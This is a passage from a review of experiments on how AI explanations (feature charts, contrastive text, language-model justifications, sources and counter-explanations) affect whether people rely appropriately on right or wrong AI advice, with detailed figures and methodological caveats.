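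*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) varied the format of explanations but kept the kind of content the same. The 283 participants, recruited online, saw the grades, family background and finances of Portuguese university students and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They answered first, then saw the AI's advice, which was right for 11 of the 15 students. Of the participants, 72 saw no explanation, 74 saw highlights in the data table, 63 saw a bar chart, and 74 read a text describing how much each feature had counted.

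When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. These averages conceal large differences between formats and between people with and without experience of AI:

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
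| Bar chart, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| All conditions, no AI experience | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| All conditions, AI experience | 47.1% | 32.3% |

Text explanations made people without AI experience switch much more often, but they switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice. Text therefore had much the same effect as the persuasive but uninformative explanation in the earlier loan calculation. Bar charts also persuaded these participants, who switched to right advice 72.6% of the time. People with AI experience did best with text, but they still missed about half their chances to correct a mistake. The researchers present this breakdown as exploratory and did not test the individual comparisons for significance.

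Spillner and colleagues describe people as 6.5 times as likely to switch with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as likely with a bar chart. These figures are odds ratios, so the change in behaviour is smaller than they suggest. If 36% of people switch without an explanation, an odds ratio of 6.5 means that 79% switch with text, a little over twice as many. The ratio for text applies only to people without AI experience, and the team's model implies a ratio of about 1.8 for people with it. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for text from about 2 to 22.

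The study's two rounds used different systems to generate the advice, which complicates the comparison further. Participants with no explanation or with highlights took part in the first round, where the researchers scripted the advice and worked backwards to produce plausible feature weights. Those with text or bar charts took part in the second, where the advice and weights came from a trained model limited to the same accuracy. The two systems could have made different mistakes, so some of the apparent effect of format may come from the change of system. Text and bar charts are safer to compare with each other, because both groups used the trained model.

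Participants may also have read little of what they saw. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The advice agreed with everyone's first answer, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them as on advice that didn't. They spent four times as long on text explanations as on AI-only advice, though much of the extra time was needed just to read a paragraph.

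### Explanations that address the person's likely answer

An explanation that lists every reason for the advice may include a lot that the reader already knows. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues argue that people learn more if the explanation focuses on the difference between the advice and the answer they were likely to give. They tested this on 628 people recruited online, who chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. An exercise scientist helped define the correct answers.

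One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and fairly inactive. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities. The system recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation, which the team calls unilateral, lists how pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation says that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for building muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

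To produce this text, the team first trained a model on the choices of people who had worked without help. This model predicted the most likely wrong answer, here resistance training. A second model, trained on the specialist's choices, supplied a weight for each aspect of an exercise. Software then compared the two exercises on each aspect:

difference = weight × (fit of the advised exercise − fit of the alternative)

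An aspect favours the advice if its difference is positive and the alternative if it is negative. The explanations leave out aspects on which the two exercises are equal, which is why Natalie's does not mention her preference for indoor activities. A language model turned the remaining aspects into sentences.

Participants did 5 cases alone, then 14 with whatever help their condition offered, then another 5 alone. The team measured learning by accuracy on the last 5 cases, adjusted for accuracy on the first 5. The advice was right in 10 of the 14 middle cases (71.4%).

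| Condition | Help in the middle block | Accuracy alone afterwards | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 32% | Not applicable |
| Unilateral | Advice and the reasons for it | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted | Advice compared with the answer people were likely to give | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random | Advice compared with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, after | Advice compared with the answer the participant had just given | 43% | 59% |

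People who saw the advice compared with the answer they were likely to give learned significantly more than those who saw unilateral explanations. The difference was 8 points, or less than half a question out of five, and the team measured it immediately, so it is unclear whether it would last. The advantage over comparison with a random alternative was smaller and only marginally significant, which leaves some doubt about whether predicting the person's answer matters or any comparison would help.

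The gain in learning did not improve decisions during assistance. In the middle block, people were right 58% of the time with unilateral explanations, 56% with the predicted alternative and 57% when they answered first, compared with 31% for people without AI. All three AI groups would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. When the advice was wrong, participants with AI were right 14% of the time, about half the rate of people working alone.

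How the researchers designed the system's mistakes helps explain why contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the system was wrong, it recommended the most common human mistake and compared it with an even less suitable exercise, so participants who weighed the two carefully would still choose a wrong answer. A comparison with the correct exercise might have worked better, but a real system that could identify the correct exercise would have recommended it.

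Answering first did not reduce overreliance either, although it has in some earlier experiments. The team suspects that explaining why people's own choice was worse made the advice more persuasive. People who answered first also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a contrastive explanation from the start.

The comparisons with the no-AI group need some caution. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI. Removing weak participants from those groups could make AI assistance look more helpful than it was. The comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations is safer because the exclusion rule applied to both groups.

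### Whether one kind is best for novices

Chen and colleagues' result suggests giving novices examples, but other direct comparisons conflict with it. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four kinds of explanation with AI advice alone: feature importance, feature contribution, similar cases and counterfactuals. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In another, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. Everyone answered 32 cases before and after seeing the advice. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

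Wang and Yin concluded that the effects of explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. Examples supported appropriate reliance less well than features did, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of examples. Wang and Yin showed only past cases that the model had predicted correctly, one with the same prediction as the current case and one with a different prediction. Participants therefore never saw the model fail on a similar case, and seeing such failures had helped most in the smaller experiment. This account is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, and everyone in Chen and colleagues' study thought aloud while working.

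In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) raised the same concern that thinking aloud may make people study examples they would otherwise skip. They gave 274 people AI advice alone or with features, examples or both, and compared answers before and after the advice. No explanation improved any measure of reliance. People whose explanations included examples relied more on wrong advice, even though these explanations appeared to make the system's predictions easier to understand. Casolin and colleagues also review earlier comparisons with mixed results. In an image-classification experiment by Humer and colleagues, examples helped people identify wrong advice and features had no significant effect. In a clinical setting, Du and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people accepted the advice.

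Feature-based explanations also have a mixed record. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment in which people matched research papers to suitable reviewers. Those who saw highlighted words made significantly worse decisions, although most of them thought the highlights were helpful. But this was a proxy task, and the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues showed that results from proxy tasks may not carry over to real decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports benefits of counterfactual explanations for people working in teams with computer agents, but counterfactual rules did not improve decisions in the insulin experiment.

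No type of explanation has come out best across tasks. The comparisons suggest that the type matters less than whether the explanation contains a sign of error that the particular user can recognise. For instance, an example-based explanation can provide such a sign by showing two similar cases that the system got wrong, but showing two that it got right may only add to the system's credibility.

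The value of an explanation also depends on what people can already do without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments, in which people identified deceptive texts or judged whether a text was positive or negative. Explanations reliably improved decisions about deception, but the two tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could add to people's unaided performance. The paper recommends running a pilot without explanations to find out what information people are missing, then choosing explanations that supply it. For example, if a pilot of the loan task showed that novices overlook the dates of late payments, displaying those dates might help them more than a bar for the number of payments.

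## Written explanations from language models

A language model can write reasons for an answer without any record of how a system reached it. For the loan applicant with nine years in one job and two old late payments, a designer could get a well-written explanation for either the right decision or the wrong one. The model might write that two late payments suggest trouble keeping up with debts if asked why the bank should refuse, or that nine years in one job suggest a steady income if asked why it should lend.

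Researchers have produced explanations for their experiments by giving a language model an answer and asking it to justify that answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to a trivia question was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had GPT-4o write three or four sentences supporting each possible answer to a science question. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, used ChatGPT to explain answers produced by BERT, an older and much smaller language model. ChatGPT saw only the text, the question and the answer, so its explanation could not describe how BERT had reached that answer.

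Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of explanations that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps people achieve their goals. The bars in a feature-based explanation are meant to be faithful, even if only roughly, whereas a written explanation can be highly plausible without being faithful at all.

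Readers often don't realize that a language model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 ChatGPT users, 9 thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had arrived at the answer, particularly when the response went step by step or cited sources. Several participants who knew the technology well disagreed. One said that the model had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find that useful.

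### When a convincing reason is evidence

An unfaithful explanation could still help a novice user. It might mention a fact she can check or a consideration she had overlooked. But a convincing explanation is evidence for the advice only if right advice comes with convincing explanations more often than wrong advice does. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice with a convincing explanation, and *b* the share of wrong advice with one. After reading a convincing explanation, the chance that the advice is right is

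*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, this equals *p*, which is what she would have believed without reading anything. She has learned nothing from how convincing the text was, though she may feel surer. This is the core of the argument that written explanations persuade people without informing them.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) offers one sign that readers come away too sure of a language model's answers. It compares people's confidence in the answers with the model's own confidence, using expected calibration error. To calculate this error, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the percentage that are right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For instance, if people are 90% confident about 60 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident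 about 40 answers, of which 50% are right, the error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 percentage points.

Across several language models and two question formats, this error was much larger for people who had read the models' standard explanations than for the models. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being overconfident. The models' confidence scores therefore contained information about which answers were unreliable that the explanations did not convey.

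### The same questions with and without reasons

Kim and colleagues tested how written explanations affect reliance on AI answers. In August 2024 they recruited 308 American adults online and gave them eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT, although they had prepared all its responses in advance. Theta was wrong on half the questions, and the researchers did not tell participants this or give them outcome feedback.

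Each response contained the answer alone or with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. Every participant saw each version twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Because Theta's response appeared straight away, the researchers measured how often participants' final answers agreed with it.

The last column below is a projection for a system that is right 80% of the time. It assumes that people would accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment.

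| Theta's response | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final accuracy (half the advice wrong) | Projected accuracy (a fifth wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

An explanation on its own raised acceptance of right advice by 11 points and of wrong advice by about 5. This gives little reason to think that explanations informed people, though they may have done so slightly. Pure persuasion might be expected to raise both rates equally, but the team reported no significant difference between the two increases, and acceptance of wrong advice was already so high that it had less room to rise.

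The participants' ratings are stronger evidence for persuasion. When people rated how well Theta's response justified its answer, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51, so *a* and *b* in the formula were about equal. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong, and less curious. Among people who saw a wrong answer, 65% of those given no explanation or sources wrote down a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% of those given an explanation.

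Some participants seem to have taken the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of a good answer. In a final questionnaire, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. The researchers had assigned explanations at random, so a missing one was no indication of whether the answer was right.

The overreliance figures are high partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted questions that people could not answer from memory, so they started with 32 based on books of odd facts and kept 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. On such questions, the wrong answer is often the one that sounds true. Many participants who were counted as accepting wrong advice would probably have given the same answer without it, so the differences between rows of the table are more reliable than the figures themselves.

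Si and colleagues (2024) found similar results in a smaller fact-checking experiment with 16 people per condition. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, explanations from a language model increased reliance, including on wrong answers, and inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce that reliance.

### Links that few people open

Compared with the answer alone, adding links to sources raised acceptance of right advice by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 10. No other addition moved the two in opposite directions. With links, people also spent longer on the questions, especially when Theta was wrong. The average time on those questions rose from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes. In their comments, 45 people said they had rejected Theta's answer because a source contradicted it.

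However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them and 20% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so the gap between 37% and 24% may partly exist because more careful people were more likely to do so. Even after opening a relevant and mostly accurate source, people still gave the wrong answer in 63% of the cases where Theta was wrong.

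The team took the sources from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, and found that all of them were real and relevant. Systems in ordinary use sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist. If most people never open the links, a bad source could make an answer seem as credible as a good one would. Several participants said that links made an answer more believable, and 29 said they had rejected answers without links.

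Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the system is right. People who saw only the sources caught more of the wrong advice, while those who also saw an explanation accepted more of the right advice. If people's acceptance rates for right and wrong advice stay the same, the two displays lead to equally many correct answers when about 57% of the advice is right. Above that, adding the explanation leads to more correct answers, although users notice fewer of the system's mistakes. If the system is right 80% of the time, people would get even more answers right by accepting all its advice.

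### Contradictions inside an explanation

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues obtained for wrong answers contradicted themselves, compared with none of the 12 for right answers. In one, the model claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. In another, it said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

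People accepted wrong advice 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when it contradicted itself. Without an explanation, they accepted it 73% of the time, averaged across cases with and without sources. A visible contradiction seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect but done little more. One participant worked out that the figures for Brazil came to about half, but in most cases people still gave the answer that the explanation had undermined.

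The researchers did not plan these contradictions, which occurred on three questions. The explanations for the other nine were consistent, so some of the 13-point difference could come from the questions themselves. A real effect is still plausible, because novices can recognise a contradiction as a sign of error without knowing the subject, as with the failed examples in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

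Suppose that a quarter of wrong explanations contradict themselves and no right ones do, as in this small set, and that the system is right 80% of the time. An explanation with a contradiction then always belongs to wrong advice. By the formula, an explanation without one belongs to right advice with probability 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75), or 84%. Looking for contradictions helps her when there is one to find, but finding none should make her only slightly more confident in the advice. A model that contradicted itself less often would give her fewer chances to catch wrong advice.

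Asking the system more questions may not help much either. In June 2024, before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched their 16 interviewees use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. Participants then returned to the same questions with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They changed their answers in 3 of 47 cases but became more confident in 19. The study was too small to measure the effect of prompting. In 7 of the 11 cases where someone answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they had checked a source.

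### Evidence on the same screen

If sources help only when people read them, designers could put the evidence in front of the reader. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people recruited online, reported in *Show me the evidence*. Each participant assessed eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two boxes beside the verdict to see the documents the model had used. The model was wrong about half the claims.

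One of the claims was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate the energy that went into building it. The model judged this false, with 31% certainty. The team compared three texts to go with such a verdict:

- A verdict explanation gave the reasons for the answer. For the windmill, it quoted a passage which stated that a turbine on a good site could pay back its energy in three years or less.
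- An uncertainty explanation gave the reasons for the certainty score, pointing out which passages in the evidence agreed or conflicted with the claim.
- The control text only restated the verdict and the percentage.

In pilot sessions, the researchers asked participants to decide whether each claim was true. Participants read the documents and ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the question. In the final version, participants had five minutes per claim and chose between using the system's prediction and doing more research.

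| Text with the verdict | Right advice used | Wrong advice used | Participants who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Participants used correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice in all three groups, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. Theta's users did much worse. All but three participants opened at least some of the evidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can inspect the evidence. They suggest that explanations quoting specific passages and easy access to the documents both helped.

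That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it directly, because everyone had the evidence. Testing it would require a group that received the same explanations without the documents. The two experiments also gave users different options. Theta's users had to commit to an answer, while the fact-checkers could decide to do more research, which is natural for anyone in doubt and carries no risk of a wrong answer. That option alone could explain much of the drop in accepted mistakes. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but might have missed a small one, such as the 4-point rise in the use of wrong advice with verdict explanations.

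The explanations made participants much less likely to open every document. They seem to have used the text as a summary and checked the evidence when something looked wrong. Some reported catching errors in the model's logic this way. Others found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing, which is understandable when three numbered points raise the model's certainty, then lower it twice.

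Participants also took shortcuts when judging the evidence. The team had removed the sources' names so that people would not judge documents by reputation, and told participants that all the sources were reasonably reliable. Participants tried to guess the sources anyway, and some gave more credit to documents that contained statistics. A reader who trusts a document because it contains numbers has only shifted her reliance from the explanation to the evidence. Sun's thesis reprints this study as a chapter, so the two publications describe the same experiment.

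### Human reasons and machine reasons

Pafla and colleagues compared explanations from language models with explanations from people, which might work better if the models explain badly. They began by asking 40 people to answer questions about short passages and explain their answers, either in writing or by highlighting words. Of the 82 written explanations, 60 only copied or paraphrased the relevant sentence. Only 6 did more, for instance by contrasting the right answer with a tempting wrong one. One person, asked for the top annual fee for day pupils at British private schools, pointed out that the higher figure in the passage, £27,000, was for boarders. Another 9 explanations rested on a misunderstanding and supported a wrong answer, and the remaining 7 were too poor to use.

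The team then gave 136 new participants eight passages, each with a question, an answer and an explanation, and asked whether the answer was right. Participants believed everything came from an AI system, including the explanations that people had written. Half the answers were wrong by design. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, which always supported the answer beside it. False explanations of correct advice are a separate issue.

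| Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| **Written, first set of questions** | |
| None | 72.5% |
| Reasons written by people | 76.7% |
| Reasons written by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Sentence copied from the passage | 67.5% |
| **Highlighted words, second set of questions** | |
| None | 79.2% |
| Highlighted by people | 71.9% |
| Highlighted by software, first method | 72.5% |
| Highlighted by software, second method | 80.8% |
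| Answer only highlighted | 71.7% |

None of the differences within either set was significant. The experiment had about 15 people per condition, enough to detect only large effects, and Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that it could not rule out modest ones. The 9-point advantage of human reasons over ChatGPT's could be real or due to chance. Participants rated highlights made by people as more helpful than those made by software, and they trusted copied sentences more than ChatGPT's wordier explanations, but they did not make significantly better decisions with the explanations they preferred.

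Whether the answer was right mattered far more. People accepted 95% of right answers but caught only 52% of wrong ones, even though the passage was on the screen and was at most 175 words long. They also rated the written explanations of right answers as better and more helpful than those of wrong answers. Theta's users made no such distinction when they saw only an explanation, but when they also had sources, they rated the justification of right answers higher (5.99 against 5.44). People may therefore be able to tell good reasons from bad ones when they have a text to check them against, though often not reliably enough to reject a wrong answer.

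Participants who trusted the system more made worse judgements, with a correlation of −0.38 between trust and accuracy, and so did those who found the explanations more helpful or satisfying. These results don't justify distrusting AI advice in general, because the system was right half the time, while people without explanations were right on well over 70% of the questions. Under those conditions, anyone inclined to reject advice would do better. The correlation might well reverse with a system that was right 95% of the time.

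### Reasons against the advice

The explanations discussed so far are one-sided, because they give only reasons for the advice. A two-sided explanation also gives reasons why the advice might be wrong. The contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment were also one-sided, because they mentioned an alternative but concluded in favour of the advice.

Srinivasan and Thomason used both kinds and chose between them based on how much the user trusted the system at that moment. They recruited people with at least an undergraduate degree to answer 30 two-option school science questions, such as whether it takes three or four units of DNA to encode an amino acid. On their own, participants were right 67% of the time. They answered first, then saw the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer. After each question, they learned the correct answer and rated their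 trust in the system from 0 to 10.

Most of the experiments used a simulated system. One version was well calibrated, meaning it was right on about 80% of the questions for which it gave 80% confidence, and its overall accuracy was 71%. Another version was overconfident and right 64% of the time. The team also ran the experiments with doctors making diagnoses.

The more people trusted the system after one question, the more often they switched to its answer on the next, whether that answer was right or wrong. The correlations between trust and switching were very high, from 0.80 to 0.95, but the team calculated them from averages at each level of trust, and individual decisions would have varied much more.

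When trust fell below 5, the adaptive system added a supporting explanation. When trust rose above 8, it kept its answer but added a counter-explanation, which listed one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. The supporting explanations made people less likely to reject right advice, and the counter-explanations made them less likely to accept wrong advice. In both cases, people's final answers became more accurate.

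The clearest figures come from a final test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. The model worked through each question ten times. Its most frequent answer became the advice, and the share of attempts that gave this answer became its confidence. Supporting explanations showed the reasoning from one of the attempts that reached the advised answer, while counter-explanations showed the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer, if there was one. The figures cover only questions where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

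| | Same display throughout | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In the experiments with the simulated system, supporting explanations reduced total errors of reliance. This is the best evidence here that written explanations do more than persuade. If they only pushed people towards the advice, they should have increased acceptance of wrong advice as much as that of right advice. Srinivasan and Thomason had predicted the reduction because they expected sceptical people to examine the reasons more critically. Explanations shown on every question gave smaller benefits and sometimes did harm, which fits that account. With the honest simulated system, these constant explanations made people with low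 trust even more likely to reject right advice, perhaps because those people had by then read many misleading explanations.

However, some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. Whenever the simulated system showed a supporting explanation, participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause with no added text reduced overreliance among people with high trust, which it can only have done by making them think again. The experiments cannot separate the effect of the reasons given in the counter-explanations from the effect of the interruption.

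Comparing only moments of low or high trust also creates a problem. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the display a person saw on early questions could affect how much they trusted the system later. The people who reached low trust in one group may therefore have differed from those who reached it in the other. Someone who distrusted the system throughout also contributed many more low-trust cases than someone who lost trust once. With 30 people per group, a few such participants could shift the results.

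Outside an experiment, the system would also have to know how much its user trusted it. Few people would rate their trust after every decision, and in lending or medicine the correct answer may take years to emerge or never be known. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, using the system's recent accuracy, its confidence and how it compared with the user. The estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.25 to 0.51) and poorly identified moments when trust was very low or very high. A system that misjudged trust could give more reasons for its advice to someone already accepting too much of it.

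## Explanations that are themselves wrong

A system can recommend the right answer and give a false reason for it. For example, it might correctly advise a bank to refuse an applicant who would have defaulted, but cite a debt the applicant never had. Few researchers have studied how people respond to such explanations. *Don’t Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) lists only three earlier studies of false explanations for right advice, including *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024), in which people identified birds.

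### Four combinations of advice and explanation

In the bird experiment, participants named the species in a photograph, and then a trained model named one. Some participants also saw the three photographs from the model's training data most similar to the new one, while others read a sentence about the bird's features. Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the model had named, even if that species was wrong. The first three cases below come from their paper, and the last is a made-up variation on the third.

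| Bird | Advice | Three similar photographs | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnolia Warbler | Magnolia Warbler | All Magnolia Warblers | Right species, right reasons |
| Nashville Warbler | Nashville Warbler | A Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart | Right species, false reasons |
| Tennessee Warbler | Orange-crowned Warbler | All Tennessee Warblers | Wrong species, reasons that expose the error |
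| Tennessee Warbler | Orange-crowned Warbler | All Orange-crowned Warblers | Wrong species, reasons that hide the error |

The matching photographs of Magnolia Warblers give a participant good reason to accept correct advice. The photographs for the Nashville Warbler show three different species, so even a participant who knows nothing about birds can see that they don't match, and she may reject correct advice as a result.

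The display did not name the species in the photographs. When they all show Tennessee Warblers, only someone who knows what an Orange-crowned Warbler looks like can tell from them that the model is wrong. A novice sees three birds that resemble the one in question and may take them as confirmation. If the photographs show Orange-crowned Warblers instead, they match the advice, and even an expert has to notice small differences from the bird in question to catch the error.

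### False accounts and true accounts of bad reasoning

An explanation can look wrong because it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, or because it accurately describes bad reasoning. For the loan system that ignores the age of late payments, a long bar beside "2 late payments" accurately shows a bad reason for the advice. A sentence attributing the same advice to low income would be a false explanation, even if the applicant's income is low.

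The odd photographs in the bird experiment may accurately reflect the model's reasoning. Software chose them by comparing features that a model had extracted from each image, so a Painted Bunting beside a Nashville Warbler suggests that those features place the two birds close together. Replacing the photographs with three Nashville Warblers would make the explanation more convincing but hide a possible flaw in the model. Developers need to fix an explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning, but when an explanation accurately shows bad reasoning, they need to fix the model instead.

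Users usually can't tell whether a wrong explanation misreports the model's reasoning or accurately reports faulty reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues judge explanations by coherence (whether the reasons fit the advice), factual correctness (whether they fit the true answer) and pertinence (whether the features they mention are visible in the image). An explanation could meet all three criteria without being faithful to how the model reached its advice. Experiments on "incorrect explanations" therefore mostly test how people respond to reasons that don't fit the advice, the true answer or the image, whatever the cause.

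### What bad explanations did to bird identification

Morrison and colleagues recruited 136 people through birding and conservation groups and through Prolific, where they selected people who worked in fields related to nature, science or animals. They tested participants on three easy birds, such as a Herring Gull, and three hard ones, such as a female Hooded Warbler. They used the scores to divide participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Many of the non-experts were probably more interested in birds than a typical novice user.

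Each person identified 12 birds, answering before and after seeing the advice, and received either photographs or text throughout. Three birds came from each combination, so half the advice was wrong. The model had correctly identified 86% of the images from which the team drew these cases.

| | Correct alone | Correct with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, text | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |
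| Experts, text | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |

Morrison and colleagues conclude that experts achieved human–AI synergy, since the system was right in only 50% of the cases, but they report no test of whether the experts' lead over the system was significant. That lead also depends on the choice of cases, because experts who are right about half the time would find it much harder to improve on a system that is right 86% of the time.

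Non-experts could hardly identify the birds, so they gained most by copying the advice. Photographs that did not match the advice made them less likely to copy it. When the advice was right and their first answer was wrong, they switched to it 26 percentage points less often with mismatched photographs than with matching ones. Their final accuracy was 37% with mismatched photographs and 49% with matching ones. This 12-point difference is about what the drop in switching would produce, since only half the advice was right.

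In the loan task, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. In the bird task, participants still have to name the species, so spotting wrong advice would have done little to raise their scores. If a suspicious-looking explanation led non-experts to reject the advice, they could lose a correct answer when the advice was right but would seldom gain one when it was wrong.

Experts could use mismatched photographs as a warning. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time with mismatched photographs but only 29% of the time with matching ones. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but these averages and the paper's regression both support this result.) Many experts seem to have given up a correct answer because they saw three consistent photographs of the wrong species. Mismatched photographs also made experts 16 percentage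 points less likely to switch to correct advice, although the evidence for this effect was weaker (p = 0.10).

Among non-experts, Morrison and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people kept a correct first answer when the system's advice was wrong. We can conclude very little from this, because there were few such cases. Non-experts gave only 46 correct first answers out of 636, and the system was also right about some of those birds.

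False text had less effect than mismatched photographs. Non-experts switched to right advice only 3 points less often with false text than with correct text, and experts' resistance to wrong advice did not change significantly either. An older model wrote the sentences, which were short and generic (one described a yellow belly, black stripes on the breast and a grey head). Many would have fitted several species, so people had little reason to be persuaded or put off by them. Current language models write much fuller descriptions, so this result may not apply to them.

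The team summarises these effects with a measure called deception of reliance. It combines the change in each of Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios between correct and incorrect explanations:

deception of reliance = √((change in relative AI reliance)² + (change in relative self-reliance)²)

For experts with photographs, the measure is √(0.16² + 0.28²), or 0.32, compared with 0.11 for experts with text. Squaring the changes removes their signs, so harmful and helpful changes both increase the score. Mismatched photographs made experts reject more right advice, which was harmful, and resist more wrong advice, which was helpful. The measure therefore shows how strongly the correctness of explanations affected people, but not whether they were better or worse off.

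### Confident wording and cognitive style

Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, which were assertive ("definitely", "clearly"), tentative ("might be", "appears to be") or neutral. Tone had no significant effect on how often people switched to correct advice or held firm against wrong advice. Each participant saw only one explanation in each tone for each combination, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

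When asked when they would prefer assertive wording, 31 of the 136 participants said it should depend on how confident the model was. One pointed out that assertive explanations had accompanied wrong identifications and could mislead people. In this experiment, tone was unrelated to the model's confidence, so paying attention to tone would not have helped participants.

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) also describes a bird experiment with 136 participants. It reports the same split into 83 experts and 53 non-experts, the same test scores, and the same 57% and 29% for experts who kept their own answer. The two papers almost certainly use the same data, so this report counts them as one experiment.

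The later paper adds a questionnaire on cognitive style, which is whether people prefer to take in information as words or images. People with a more visual style switched to correct advice more often, but were less likely to reject wrong advice. People with a more verbal style seemed to reject wrong advice more often with text than with photographs. This last result has a p-value of 0.081 and is significant only because the team set its threshold at 0.1. With that threshold and 18 hypotheses, one or two would be expected to pass by chance even if none were true. The findings on style need to be tested in a new experiment before designers rely on them.

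### What people knew after the help ended

A person who accepts correct advice because of a false explanation gets the case right but may learn something untrue. Spitzer and colleagues tested this in August 2024 with 160 people recruited online in the United States, assigning 40 to each of four groups. Participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They did 6 alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, then 6 more alone. Finally, they described each style in their own words.

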